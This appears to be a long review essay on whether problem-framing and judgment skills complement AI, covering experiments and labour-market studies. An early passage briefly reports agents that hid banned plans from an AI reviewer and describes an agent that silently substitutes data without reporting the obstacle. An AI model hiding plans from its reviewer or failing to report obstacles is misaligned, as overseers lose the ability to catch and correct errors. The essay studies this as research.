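Agents are fairly good at finding errors in one another's work. In Gao and Xiao's system for rechecking published studies, one agent wrote the code and another reviewed it, and work continued only once the reviewer had no serious objections. Across the ten studies, the reviewers found five errors that would have made the results untrustworthy and about 40 other major ones. One agent labelled an invalid procedure as a randomisation test, and another built a check that was contaminated by the effect under study. Both errors would have produced plausible numbers, and the reviewing agent caught them before any person looked at the work.

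That is more than most human reviewers manage, judging by the *BMJ* study, where they found about three of nine planted errors. But the *BMJ* researchers knew how many errors there were, while Gao and Xiao could count only those that somebody found. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that undetected errors could make automated research on AI safety fail even if no agent sabotages it. Where no clear test exists, both the agents and the people supervising them could miss systematic errors and become wrongly confident.

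Review also works better for correcting errors than for guiding choices. In Gao and Xiao's first experiment, where there was no single right answer, AI reviews left the spread of answers unchanged.

An agent can also hide something its supervisor needs to know or fail to report it, and the omission can do as much harm. In eight of the 39 cheating attempts that Chen and colleagues caught, the agent tried to disguise a banned plan from the AI reviewer that had to approve it.

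An agent evaluating the mayor's retraining scheme might be unable to open the statewide job register and use the city's records instead without saying so. Its report would then put the gain at 2 points instead of 8, and checking the arithmetic would not reveal the error. The navy could divide the design of a battleship between departments because the departments reported problems to the people who could change the plan. When an agent doesn't report an obstacle, the person in charge loses the chance to correct the resulting error.

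### Which of these is safest for people?

Of the three, choosing methods looks like the least secure human skill. Experienced researchers' ideas did not measurably help Chen and colleagues' agents, and even when there is no score to guide the choice, people do not appear to choose methods more consistently than models do. People are still needed to notice when a whole family of methods is missing, as when 150 agents all fitted a trend line, though running several companies' models side by side may reveal some of these gaps.

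Recovering from error is in between. Agents increasingly repair mistakes that cause a visible failure, such as a crash or a failed test. People still have an advantage with other mistakes, especially if they know how the data was produced and what a believable answer looks like. But that advantage could shrink, since Gao and Xiao's reviewing agents already caught some errors that would have produced plausible numbers.

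Of the three skills, combining evidence looks the most likely to remain a human one, although the direct evidence for this is thin and simple formulas beat experts at it long ago. An agent that improves by trial and error needs a score, and a one-off question like the mayor's doesn't come with one, so somebody will still have to weigh the interviews against the job records and defend the result.

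## Do people who frame problems well get more out of AI?

If judgment complements AI, as Agrawal and colleagues predict, people who are good at framing problems and weighing evidence should gain more from AI. To test this, researchers have to measure the skill separately, then compare how people perform with and without AI. Several experiments come close to this test, but the researchers usually measured a related skill, and in most cases they wrote the problem themselves.

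### Is working with AI a separate skill?

In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) tried to separate how well people solve problems alone from how well they solve them with a model. They used data on 667 people who answered multiple-choice questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning, first alone and then while chatting with either GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, both already old by late 2026. Working alone, people got 55.5% of the questions right, GPT-4o got 71% and Llama got 39%. GPT-4o raised people's chance of a correct answer by about 24 percentage points, and Llama raised it by about 16 even though it scored lower than people did alone. People did better with AI even on questions that the model could not solve alone, so they were not simply copying its answers.

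To estimate each person's skills, Riedl and Weidmann used item response theory, a method common in exam design. Each question has a difficulty and each person has an ability, both on the same scale. Someone whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of getting the question right, and someone whose ability is one unit higher has a 73% chance. Riedl and Weidmann gave everyone two abilities, one for working alone and one for working with AI, and estimated how closely the two were related. Adding the second ability improved the predictions considerably, which would not have happened if a single ability explained people's answers.

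The correlation between ability alone and ability with AI was 0.34, so the people who did best alone were likely, but far from certain, to do best with AI. That figure may be too low, because most people answered only three questions alone. Among those who answered six, the correlation was 0.64. Even at the top of the plausible range for that correlation, solo ability would explain less than two-thirds of the differences in ability with AI.

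Solo ability mattered less when people worked with AI. One extra unit of solo ability raises a person's chance of answering correctly from 50% to 73% when working alone, but only from 50% to about 61% with AI. The part of people's skill with AI that was unrelated to solo ability helped more on questions the model tended to get right. AI substituted for the first skill and complemented the second, which may help explain why experiments disagree about whether AI does more for weaker or stronger workers. Premise 5 depends on a pattern like this, but the skill that AI complemented was skill at working with a chatbot, which may have little to do with framing.

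Riedl and Weidmann partly explain what that skill consists of. They had language models score people's messages for signs of theory of mind, the capacity to work out what somebody else knows and intends. Here that meant considering what information the AI had and writing accordingly, for example by supplying a fact it had no access to. People who did more of this did better with AI. The estimate for solo work was also positive, but too uncertain to show whether they did better alone.

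The correlation between these scores and the AI-specific part of people's ability was modest, at 0.22, which accounts for about 5% of the differences between people. The AI also gave better answers on questions where someone showed more theory of mind than usual, which a fixed trait such as experience with chatbots can't explain. But the scores come from the messages, and a clear and complete message might get a better answer whatever its author was thinking about. Riedl and Weidmann acknowledge that their design can't establish the cause.

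Another experiment suggests that the skill also applies to working with people. Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people each lead six teams of people and six teams of AI agents through puzzles, such as finding out why a machine had broken down. Each leader had three followers, and no one on the team had enough clues to solve the puzzle alone. The leader had to question the others, put the clues together and say how likely each of five answers was.

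Weidmann and colleagues assigned the human followers at random and predicted each team's score from its members' individual skills, so they could credit a leader whose teams kept beating the prediction. A good leader (one standard deviation above average) solved 53% of the problems and a bad one 10%. After correcting for measurement noise, they found a correlation of 0.81 between leaders' results with AI agents and their results with people. The correlation was still 0.69 after they controlled for fluid intelligence, typing speed and skill at solving such puzzles alone.

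The good leaders asked more questions and their teams took more turns in conversation, but they did not use more words. This is the best evidence from these experiments that asking questions helps. But the leaders already knew what they had to find out, and asked questions to collect clues. Someone could be excellent at this and still pick the wrong problem to work on. Because no leader could do the task without followers, the experiment shows who leads AI agents well but not who gains most from having them.

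### Who gains when the AI may be wrong?

Riedl and Weidmann found nobody who clearly did worse with AI when people could chat with it about multiple-choice questions. They also applied the same method to an older dataset, in which 1,621 people received AI recommendations with explanations but could not reply. But there, people did worse with the AI's advice than without it on every question where the AI was wrong.

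Dell'Acqua and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, found the same danger in professional work, although the consultants in their experiment could talk to the AI. They ran it in 2023 with GPT-4 and 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants. About half worked on 18 product-development tasks that suited the model. Those with AI completed 12.2% more tasks, worked 25.1% faster and produced clearly better work.

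The other consultants worked on a business problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. Like the analyst of the retraining scheme, they had to combine figures with interviews of customers and company staff.

| Group | Correct answers | Average time | Rated coherence of the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
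| GPT-4 and a short guide to prompting | 60% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

Dell'Acqua and colleagues report that AI users were "19% less likely" to be right. This is a difference in percentage points, between 84% for people without AI and an average of about 65% for the two AI groups, so the relative drop was about 22%. The groups that made more mistakes also got higher marks for coherence, so a manager who read only the finished reports might have preferred the less accurate work.

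The prompting guide did not help and may have done harm, though with about 120 people in each group, the 11-point gap between the two AI groups could be due to chance. This fits Acar's view that wording requests well is a minor skill. The study did not test his claim about problem formulation, because senior consultants had written the problem for everyone.

In another experiment with GPT-4, people brought their own problems. Otis, Clarke and colleagues (2024), in *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, gave some of 640 small business owners in Kenya an AI adviser on WhatsApp and the rest a standard business guide, which almost none of them used. Owners asked about anything from hatching chickens to bankruptcy, and the adviser answered each question with three to five suggestions. On average, the adviser made no detectable difference to revenue or profit.

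The average combined different results for weaker and stronger businesses. Among owners whose businesses had been doing worse than the median, those with the adviser did nearly 10% worse than those without it. Among the other owners, those with the adviser did about 15% better, but that gain is less certain because its 95% interval just includes zero.

Otis and colleagues changed their explanation for the split. In a February 2024 version of their paper, they concluded from the chat logs that the weaker owners did worse because they had asked for help with harder tasks, which would have made choosing what to ask the decisive skill. In a later version, they reported that the two groups did not differ in the number or kind of questions they asked, the advice they received, or how likely they were to act on it, but did differ in which suggestions they followed. Weaker owners tended to take generic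 advice to cut prices and advertise, which costs money and may not suit the business. Stronger owners picked out specific changes, such as another source of power during blackouts or a new detergent for a car wash.

Otis and colleagues kept the later explanation in the version published in *Management Science*. In *How AI Helps the Best and Hurts the Rest*, a 2026 article for managers, they say that the weaker owners lacked the judgment to filter out bad advice. If they are right, the valuable skill was weighing answers rather than asking questions. This explanation is tentative, because the same experiment had earlier supported a different one, and the analysis of the logs was exploratory in both versions. Comparing question types could also miss differences in how well owners understood their problems, since two owners can ask about the same topic with very different ideas of what is wrong.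 And businesses that were already doing well may have had more money to spend on promising ideas, as well as owners with better judgment.

Both experiments used a model now more than three years old. A 2026 model might well solve the consultants' problem or give a struggling shopkeeper better advice. But people would still run into problems too hard for the model, since the strongest models of late 2026 failed to meet Epoch AI's standard on its staff's work. As models improve, errors will become rarer, and catching them will be a different kind of job.

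Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi (2026), in *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?*, set out when a person and an AI together beat both of them working separately. They consider yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a scan shows a disease. If the final decision changes only when the two disagree, the comparison with the AI comes down to two numbers:

pair's accuracy − AI's accuracy = errors the person fixes − correct answers the person spoils.

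Suppose an AI improves but the doctor using it doesn't. Working alone, the doctor is right in 60 of 100 cases, and the doctor's mistakes are unrelated to the AI's. The doctor overrules the AI three times in four when only the doctor is right, and one time in eight when only the AI is right.

| Cases out of 100 | AI alone is right in 80 | AI alone is right in 95 |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 48 | 57 |
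| Only the doctor right | 12 | 3 |
| Only the AI right | 32 | 38 |
| Both wrong | 8 | 2 |
| Errors the doctor fixes | 9 | 2.25 |
| Correct answers the doctor spoils | 4 | 4.75 |
| Final decisions that are right | 85 | 92.5 |

With the same skill at spotting errors, the doctor adds 5 points to the weaker AI and takes 2.5 away from the stronger one. To help the stronger AI, the doctor would have to overrule it much more selectively. Campagner and colleagues, who analyzed seven clinical studies, also describe a "dominance trap", in which people correct a much stronger AI less than they should. So the benefit of the doctor's skill could disappear even faster than in the example.

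This is bad news for people who expect to be paid for checking answers, at least where the AI and the person do the same task. It matters less for people who frame problems, because they contribute before there is any answer to overrule. The doctor in the example and the AI both answer a question that somebody else chose.

### Does changing how people work with AI help?

Two experiments from 2026 tested whether a different way of working with AI produces better results, and neither found a clear benefit.

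Farach, Cambon and colleagues (2026) ran their study, *Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration*, with 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. The researchers work for Microsoft, which makes Copilot, the AI assistant that all the participants used. In the second of two tasks, each employee wrote a response to public concerns about AI, such as job losses and energy use. Beforehand, some had ordinary training in Copilot's features, and the rest had "partnership training", which taught them to treat AI as a thought partner, or a smart intern who needs context and feedback, instead of a search engine. Teaching people to supply context and go back and forth with AI is close to teaching them to frame problems.

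In the main comparison, employees with partnership training averaged 18.1 out of 20 and the others 17.3, a difference that could easily be chance. Farach and colleagues then noticed that 68% of documents had received full marks, which left little room for higher scores, and compared the share of perfect scores instead. That share was 77% with partnership training and 62% without.

That second comparison is only a reason to run another experiment. The researchers chose it after seeing the scores. Only 87 of the 194 people in the partnership group handed in a document, compared with 123 of 194 in the other group. If the people who dropped out were the weaker writers, the apparent benefit could disappear or reverse. The scores may also have been high because a language model did the grading. Human graders gave a sample of the same documents an average of 11.8.

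In the first task, pairs of employees wrote a plan together. Half had to follow a protocol in which they met by video, talked the plan through and had Copilot draft it from the transcript. These pairs scored 10.7 out of 22, while pairs who worked however they liked scored 15.6. Some of the gap came from the grader's preference for longer documents, and many pairs had trouble meeting. The protocol groups also worked in the afternoon and the others in the morning, though tiredness alone is unlikely to explain a gap this large. The same people went on to the partnership training, so they may have been frustrated when they started the second task.

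In *Beyond Better Ideas*, Chen, Pradhan and colleagues (2026) studied research proposals, which seem a natural place to test framing. Thirty-five student teams, some working with AI and others made up only of people, each wrote a one-page proposal and revised it a week later. Human reviewers rated the proposals from teams with AI 0.04 points higher on a five-point scale (95% interval −0.31 to 0.40). Revision raised scores by 0.18 points, and teams without AI gained at least as much from it.

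The gain from revision fits the idea that steering matters, since revising means finding what is wrong with a first attempt and changing it. But every team revised, so it is unclear how much of the gain came from an extra week's work. The comparison between the two kinds of team is also rough, because they worked on the same research question in only one case out of 20. More importantly, the researchers wrote the questions in advance and the students chose the methods, so the experiment can't show whether AI helps people find better questions or whether people who find good questions benefit more from AI.

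GPT-4.1, one of the AI judges that Chen, Pradhan and their colleagues tried, gave the AI-assisted proposals an overall advantage of 0.18 points, while the human reviewers gave them almost none. A researcher who relied only on GPT-4.1 would have concluded that AI had helped.

The closest evidence on problem formulation in ordinary work comes from a study with no control group. The Stanford researchers Pratt and Valentine spent 18 months studying how Google staff adopted AI. *Five strategies for deeper AI adoption at work* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that many employees got stuck in "simple substitution", handing an existing task to AI and finding that it took more effort than it saved. Those who became regular users started with whatever was blocking their work, looked for a tool that fitted it, and redesigned their work around that tool.

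That is a fair description of opportunity judgment. But the employees who took up AI enthusiastically may also have been keener, more able or freer to change their own jobs. Using AI regularly also doesn't necessarily mean producing better work. Gonzalez works for Google, which sells AI tools, and the advice to look "beyond a chatbot" suits the company. The account can help researchers decide what to measure in an experiment, but it can't replace one.

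### How would an experiment isolate framing?

None of these studies separates problem formulation from general ability, subject knowledge and motivation. People brought their own problems only in the Kenya and Google studies, and neither research team measured beforehand how well people framed them. The other studies mostly show what happens after somebody has framed the problem, which is useful for testing the other parts of intellectual agency.

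A better experiment would recruit people from one field, such as city policy analysts, and test their subject knowledge and reasoning. Each analyst would then turn a few vague requests into written briefs. To score the briefs on usefulness rather than polish, the researchers could run the same AI agent on each one several times. The people who made the requests could then judge which results answered them, without knowing who wrote the briefs. The analysts whose briefs scored highest would count as strong framers.

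In the main stage, the researchers would randomly assign each analyst to work with or without AI and, separately, to receive either a vague request, like the mayor's question about retraining, or a precise brief that an expert had written from that request. All the analysts would earn more for better work, to reduce differences in effort. The invented scores below, out of 100, show the pattern that would support the usual claim.

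| Task | Strong framers | Weak framers |
|---|---|---|
| Vague request, no AI | 50 | 40 |
| Vague request, with AI | 70 | 48 |
| Prepared brief, no AI | 60 | 55 |
| Prepared brief, with AI | 75 | 70 |

AI adds 20 points for strong framers and 8 for weak ones when the request is vague, but 15 for both when they get a prepared brief. Strong framers gain more only when there is framing to do, so their extra 12 points come from framing. If they also gained 12 points more with a prepared brief, the cause would probably be something broader, such as intelligence, diligence or skill with chatbots.

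Such an experiment would need about 1,400 analysts to have an 80% chance of detecting that 12-point difference, if scores have a standard deviation of 20 points and each analyst does one task. That is nearly twice as many analysts as Dell'Acqua and colleagues had. Giving each analyst several tasks would reduce the number.

The researchers should add a group in which a current model interviews the analyst about the vague request and then writes the brief. Suppose weak framers in that group scored 70, the same as strong framers who worked with AI on a vague request. People would still differ in how well they frame problems, but employers would have little reason to pay extra for that skill.

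## Do employers pay and hire for these skills?

Experiments can measure what a skill adds to someone's work, but Premise 5 is about the labour market, where a skill earns a premium only if employers want it, can recognise it and have trouble finding it. Nobody records pay for problem formulation itself, but economists have studied the related question of whether employers pay more for deciding what to do than for doing it.

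### Decision-making before language models

Deming (2021), in *The Growing Importance of Decision-Making on the Job*, searched American job adverts for words such as "judgment", "problem-solving", "planning" and "prioritizing". He estimated that 6% of jobs required decision-making in 1960 and 34% in 2018, with nearly half of the rise coming after 2007. Most of the rise happened within occupations, rather than through growth in the number of managers. Over roughly the same period, the share of all wages that went to managers and related occupations rose from 15% to 32%.

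The age at which earnings peak also rose, from the late thirties to the mid-fifties. Deming's explanation is that people in these jobs use past experience to predict how each possible action would turn out. Varied work takes longer to learn from than routine work, so pay keeps rising for longer.

The adverts are a rough measure. "Planning" covers drawing up a staff rota as well as setting a company's strategy. The figures up to 2000 come from three newspapers, and the later ones come from online adverts, which have room for more words. However, this change of source can't explain the growth since 2007.

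### A game about assigning workers

Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *Economic Decision-Making Skill Predicts Income in Two Countries*, tested individuals to measure how well they allocate limited resources, which an earlier version of the work called "allocative skill". In their Assignment Game, the player is a manager who must give each of three or four fictional workers a different task. The screen shows each worker's output at every task on several days, with each day's figures visible for two seconds. Output varies from day to day, so the player has to estimate averages. After a quick review of all the workers together, the player has ten seconds to assign the tasks. The score is the team's average output.

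The game has a trap, which Caplin and colleagues illustrate with three workers and tasks A, B and C.

| Approach | Worker 1 | Worker 2 | Worker 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give each worker in turn the best task still free | A, producing 6 | B, producing 5 | C, producing 5 | 16 |
| Compare all the workers before deciding | B, producing 5 | C, producing 4 | A, producing 10 | 19 |

Worker 1 is better at A than at B, but worker 3 is so good at A that the team does better if worker 1 is moved. Players found the best assignment in 52% of the three-worker problems and took the one-at-a-time shortcut in 18%. With four workers, they did so in 43% and 23%. The shortcut was by far the most common mistake, which suggests that players were saving attention and not just mixing up the numbers.

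Caplin and colleagues gave the game to 1,008 full-time workers in the United States and 2,297 workers in Denmark. People who scored one standard deviation higher earned about 8% more in the United States and 6% more in Denmark. In the American sample, the gap was still about $5,200 a year after controlling for education, demographics, and scores on tests of IQ, numeracy and the ability to resist an obvious wrong answer. None of those three scores clearly predicted income once the game score was included. But the game and the IQ test overlap, and in many versions of the analysis Caplin and colleagues could not rule out that both mattered equally. The Danish players took no IQ or numeracy test.

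The link was stronger in jobs that involve more decisions. In the quarter of jobs ranked highest for decision-making, one standard deviation more skill went with about 10% higher pay in the United States and 7% in Denmark. In the lowest quarter, skill made no difference to pay. The ranking gives weight to "developing objectives and strategies", which is close to problem formulation. But Caplin and colleagues observed in *Allocative Skill* (2023) that schoolteachers and social workers make more decisions than average and earn less than the median.

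Playing the game well resembles framing a problem well in that the player has to work out which information matters and resist settling on the first arrangement that looks good. But the game is a well-posed problem, because it supplies the goal, the permitted moves and the score. With four workers there are only 24 possible assignments, and a simple program could check them all instantly. The skill is closer to payoff judgment, knowing which action is best, than to opportunity judgment, and in Agrawal and colleagues' model a better tool can lower the value of payoff judgment. So these results are good evidence that employers rewarded careful decisions before language models spread, but weak evidence that they will keep doing so.

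### Fewer young workers in exposed jobs

The most closely watched evidence since then comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million American workers a month. The paper ranked occupations by how many of their tasks language models could help with, and compared employment in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, with June 2026.

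Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young people's employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). A year earlier the shortfall was 15%. Older workers had no comparable gap, and employment of people aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the most exposed jobs. Dismissals and resignations did not rise, so the gap came mostly from firms hiring fewer young people.

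Brynjolfsson and colleagues then used Anthropic's records of how people use Claude to separate occupations where AI mostly does tasks for people from those where it mostly helps people do them. For the youngest workers, heavier use of AI to do tasks was associated with falling employment, but heavier use to help people was not. For workers in their forties, heavier use to help people was associated with slightly higher employment.

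To conclude that AI replaces people who carry out instructions and protects people with judgment, as many readers do, one must assume that AI caused the gap and that judgment protected the older workers.

### Did AI cause the gap?

Interest rates also rose sharply in 2022, technology firms ended a burst of hiring, and many offices had recently moved to remote work, which may make it harder to train beginners. Brynjolfsson and colleagues checked each of these as a possible explanation. The table shows the difference in employment growth, in percentage points, between the most and least exposed fifths of occupations for workers aged 22 to 25.

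| What the estimate allows for | Firms in the data since 2018 | Firms in the data since 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

Interest rates look like a poor explanation, because the gap kept widening long after rates had peaked. The measure of which occupations are sensitive to rates is limited, since it dates from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods. Earlier over-hiring explains more. Exposed jobs pulled ahead by about 13 points early in the pandemic and have since fallen back by about 30, so a little under half of the fall reversed that earlier gain. The results also barely change without technology firms or computer occupations.

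The role of remote work is less settled. Lambert and Schindler, using online professional profiles and job adverts, found that accounting for remote work considerably weakened the link with AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not reproduce this in the payroll data.

Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Controlling for it removes between half and two-thirds of the gap, and neither figure in the last row is clearly different from zero. Something other than AI may have hurt young graduates, such as the disruption of their schooling. But language models are good at the textbook knowledge that degrees certify, so controlling for education may also remove part of AI's effect. Young workers have also lost ground in exposed jobs that few graduates do, which a problem with graduates would not explain.

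The size of the gap is also uncertain for the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, it was about 13 points in the payroll data but only 2 points in the Census Bureau's much broader American Community Survey, where the margin of error includes zero. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, a shorter account of the same work, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) trace the difference mainly to education, health care and public administration. They present the gap as a description, not an estimate of AI's effect, which seems right, though AI is a plausible cause of part of it.

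### Was it judgment that protected older workers?

Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI replaces codified knowledge, which people can learn from books, and complements tacit knowledge, which they pick up through practice. Jobs for experienced workers did grow faster in occupations that rely more on tacit knowledge. But their index of tacit knowledge counts required experience, on-the-job training, and activities such as coaching others, resolving conflicts and working with machinery, while analysing data counts as codified. An occupation could score high on that index even if nobody in it has to frame a problem.

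A simpler explanation is that American firms have recently hired and dismissed few people, which protects anyone who already has a job, whatever their skills. That can't be the whole explanation, because keeping existing staff couldn't by itself produce growth of 10%. Still, workers' age is only weak evidence of how good their questions are.

Deming suggested in 2021 that machine learning might have more impact where experience used to matter most, because machine learning and experience both turn past cases into predictions. Employment by age has so far shown the opposite pattern.

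Pay should be more informative, since employers should pay more for a scarcer skill. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found little difference in base pay between jobs more and less exposed to AI. In exposed jobs, pay grew slightly more slowly for people who stayed with the same employer, while starting pay grew slightly faster for older new recruits. The figures leave out bonuses, commission and shares, which matter most in well-paid exposed jobs, and firms often adjust salaries slowly.

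In *AI is simultaneously aiding and replacing workers, wage data suggest*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, Davis found no overall relationship between exposure to AI and wage growth after 2022 across 205 occupations. But the relationship varied with an occupation's experience premium, the percentage by which experienced workers out-earn beginners. Where the premium is zero, one standard deviation more exposure to AI went with annual wage growth about 0.28 percentage points lower. Where the premium is among the highest, as it is for lawyers and credit analysts, the same difference in exposure went with growth about 0.2 points higher.

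This is the closest thing to a wage test of the claim. The result is in the predicted direction, but the effect is small and a fall in junior hiring could also explain it. Suppose an occupation has five beginners on $25 an hour and five experienced workers on $50. If one beginner leaves and isn't replaced, the average wage rises by 3.7% even though nobody gets a raise. If the experienced workers earned $27.50 instead, the average would rise by only 0.5%. A fall in junior hiring would therefore raise average pay most in occupations where experienced workers earn much more than beginners, which is where Davis found the fastest growth.

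### What employers ask for in job adverts

Dodini and Smith, in *Job postings show early signs of AI automation impact*, compared Texas job adverts for occupations that differ by ten percentage points in the share of tasks AI can automate. By early 2025, firms had cut adverts for the more automatable occupations by about 8% relative to the others. Long-established firms cut back as much as the overall market, so the decline was not mainly due to new companies that need fewer staff.

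Fewer than half of the adverts required more than two years' experience, and very few required more than five. They therefore provide evidence mostly about junior work, and little about demand for the judgment that comes with long experience.

The skills that employers list in job adverts are a more direct clue. In *How Generative AI Adoption Alters the Demand for Cognitive and Social Skills*, Gulati, Marchetti and colleagues (2025) analysed seven million adverts from 595 large American companies. They compared roles where employers began asking for generative AI skills with roles where they didn't, before and after ChatGPT's release. They included problem solving, critical thinking and decision-making among cognitive skills, and communication and negotiation among social skills.

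Relative to the other roles, cognitive skills kept the same share of all the skills listed, and the share of social skills fell by 3.4%. Employers still asked for social skills but added others, mainly in finance, human resources and law, to jobs outside those departments. Adding one finance skill to an advert that lists 30 skills, one of them social, cuts the social share by about 3%. Gulati and colleagues think AI lets employees do administrative work that they used to pass to specialists.

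If AI had made problem solving much more valuable in these jobs, employers might have emphasized it more in their adverts, but they did not. However, adverts don't show how much of a skill employers want or what they will pay for it. The same phrase, "problem solving", could have meant fixing a spreadsheet in 2021 and directing several agents in 2024.

### Do the valuable skills become interpersonal?

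Other evidence suggests that people's advantage is moving away from intellectual work altogether. In *Future of Work with AI Agents*, Shao, Zope and colleagues (2025) built the WORKBank database from the views of 1,500 workers and 52 AI experts on 844 tasks. The experts rated how much human involvement each task needs, from 1, where an agent can do it alone, to 5, where the agent can't function without a person. Shao and colleagues then ranked skills twice, by the average wage of the jobs that use them and by the human involvement their tasks need.

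Analysing information ranked high for wages but much lower for human involvement. Skills that involve dealing with people and organising work ranked higher for human involvement than for wages. If the experts are right, it is risky to expect "intellectual" skills in general to hold their value, because a lot of well-paid intellectual work is analysis. There is a better case for decision-making and judging quality, which were both among the ten skills that needed people most.

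The ratings are a kind of forecast and don't measure what employers did. Pairs of experts often disagreed, with an agreement score of 0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The ratings also date from early 2025, when the experts considered mathematicians one of only two occupations in which continuous human involvement was the norm, and two of the mathematicians interviewed saw no use for AI in their work. About eighteen months later, according to Hadari and Koberda, Alpöge and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis. One of the same mathematicians raised a question that has held up better, which was whether AI could propose something new instead of solving problems people had set.

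Gulati and colleagues' adverts contradict the forecast in any case, since employers did not put more weight on social skills in the jobs that adopted AI. The two kinds of skill may also be harder to separate than the categories imply. *Skills and human capital in the labor market* (Deming and Silliman, 2025) groups social and decision-making skills together as "higher-order capacities". To find out what the mayor means by a retraining scheme that "works", an analyst has to ask the mayor and notice when the answer is evasive. If interpersonal skills gain value, some of the gain could go to people who frame problems by talking to those who have the problems.

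### What employers say and what they do

Employers have long said they want problem solvers. The Alliance for Decision Education's *Harvard Study*, a post from a group that promotes the teaching of decision-making, cites a survey from before language models in which more than 91% of companies looked for problem-solving skills in graduates. But employers can pay nothing extra for a skill that almost all of them want, either because enough applicants have it or because interviewers can't tell who does. An employer can also state a preference in a survey without committing to act on it.

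Hoodline's *Texas companies rush into AI say hiring has barely budged* (2026) reports on a Dallas Fed survey of 313 executives in May 2026. Among firms that used AI, 76% reported no effect on the number of people they employed, and 10% said they needed fewer. This is compatible with Dodini and Smith's estimate, also for Texas, that AI reduced the total number of job adverts by about 2.6% in 2025. Many executives could easily overlook a change of that size, especially if it happened through unfilled vacancies.

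### Could any wage series detect a premium?

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics comes closest to measuring these skills. Its staff score each job on four factors and use the total to place it on one of 15 work levels. One factor, "job controls and complexity", runs from 100 points for people who follow set procedures to 1,950 for people who must define objectives, plan the work and develop new methods, which is very close to intellectual agency.

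The published wages combine this factor with knowledge, contacts with other people and physical conditions. A job can therefore reach a high level through specialised knowledge even if the worker has little freedom to choose goals. Pay at the same level also varies greatly between occupations. At the levels the bureau groups as "experienced", credit analysts averaged $64.28 an hour and social workers for children, families and schools averaged $32.44. Davis's experience premium comes from the bureau's wage estimates, in which "experienced" means a grade of work, not years in the job.

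The bureau could publish wages by job-control score for jobs that need similar knowledge. If AI raises the value of setting one's own goals, the pay gap between high-scoring and low-scoring jobs should widen fastest in occupations exposed to AI. These data would still describe the job, not the worker's skill, and employers may pay people who set objectives more because they take the blame when things go wrong.

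Measuring the skill itself would mean testing people and linking their scores to their pay, as Caplin and colleagues did in Denmark. Their earnings data are from 2022, before most firms had used a language model, and so provide a baseline. The researchers could give the same game to a new sample of workers and match the scores to current earnings. If the 6% premium has shrunk, software may already be making the decisions that those workers used to make. To learn about problem formulation, the researchers would have to add a task in which players choose the goal.

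## Can these skills be taught, and does using AI wear them down?

A course that taught problem formulation well would help the people who took it, but if enough people took it, the skill would stop being scarce and any premium for it would shrink. The supply of skilled people also depends on practice, and people who hand their work to AI may practice less.

### Teaching founders to state a theory

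The best evidence that people can learn to frame problems comes from business founders. *A scientific approach to entrepreneurial decision-making* (Camuffo, Gambardella and colleagues, 2024) combined four randomised trials, begun between 2016 and 2019, with 759 firms in Milan, Turin and London. Founders in the treatment and control groups took the same number of classes, and each instructor taught both groups. In the first trial, everyone had ten sessions, according to *A Scientific Approach to Entrepreneurial Decision-Making* (Gambardella, Camuffo and Cordova).

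Both groups also learned the same tools, including the business model canvas, a one-page chart of a firm's customers, costs, partners and so on. The control group filled in the chart and discussed it, as students on business courses usually do. The treatment group also had to explain why each part of the business would create value for customers and how the parts depended on one another. They then turned that explanation into hypotheses and designed surveys or experiments to test them. The instructors told them whether each test fitted its hypothesis.

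A London founder who sold consumer electronics had a theory that customers know little about technology and only want their problem solved, so a shop should advertise solutions and hide technical details. To test it, he advertised some memory cards as the right card for a particular device and left the others as ordinary products. The relabelled cards sold much better, and memory cards grew to a third of his business.

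About 34% of all the founders abandoned their idea during the study, and the training raised that share by 9.8 percentage points. If the groups were the same size, about 39% of trained founders and 29% of the others abandoned theirs. Trained founders were also more likely to make one or two major changes of direction, and less likely to make none or more than two. The 2016 trial in Milan, with only 116 firms, had suggested that trained founders changed direction more often.

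Camuffo and colleagues count quitting as a success because it frees people from bad projects. That is plausible, but nobody can observe how the abandoned ideas would have done. The pattern of changes is more persuasive, because a founder who changes direction once or twice has probably learned something from the evidence, while one who changes six times may just be guessing. Trained firms' revenue also grew faster on average, although many firms in the sample earned nothing.

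*Causal Reasoning and Performance* (Camuffo, Gambardella and Jannace, 2025) compared founders trained to form and test theories with founders trained only to gather evidence and a control group, in eight trials with 1,556 young firms in eight countries. Sales growth was 1.7 times higher among founders who learned to form theories than in either of the other groups. Training in evidence alone had no significant short-term benefit. Most of the benefit therefore seems to come from learning to form theories, the part of the course closest to problem formulation, and a firm that only teaches its staff to run more experiments may gain little.

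The founders in the four earlier trials already had a problem they thought worth solving, so the training sharpened their questions but did not teach them to find new ones. Creativity courses often try to teach that too. In 2024 the psychologists Ut Na Sio and Hugues Lortie-Forgues combined 169 studies of creativity training and found an average gain of about half a standard deviation, which fell to about 0.3 standard deviations after they corrected for journals' tendency to publish successes. They also found that many of the studies had weak designs, so the true gain may be even smaller.

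### Teaching people to weigh sources and recover from mistakes

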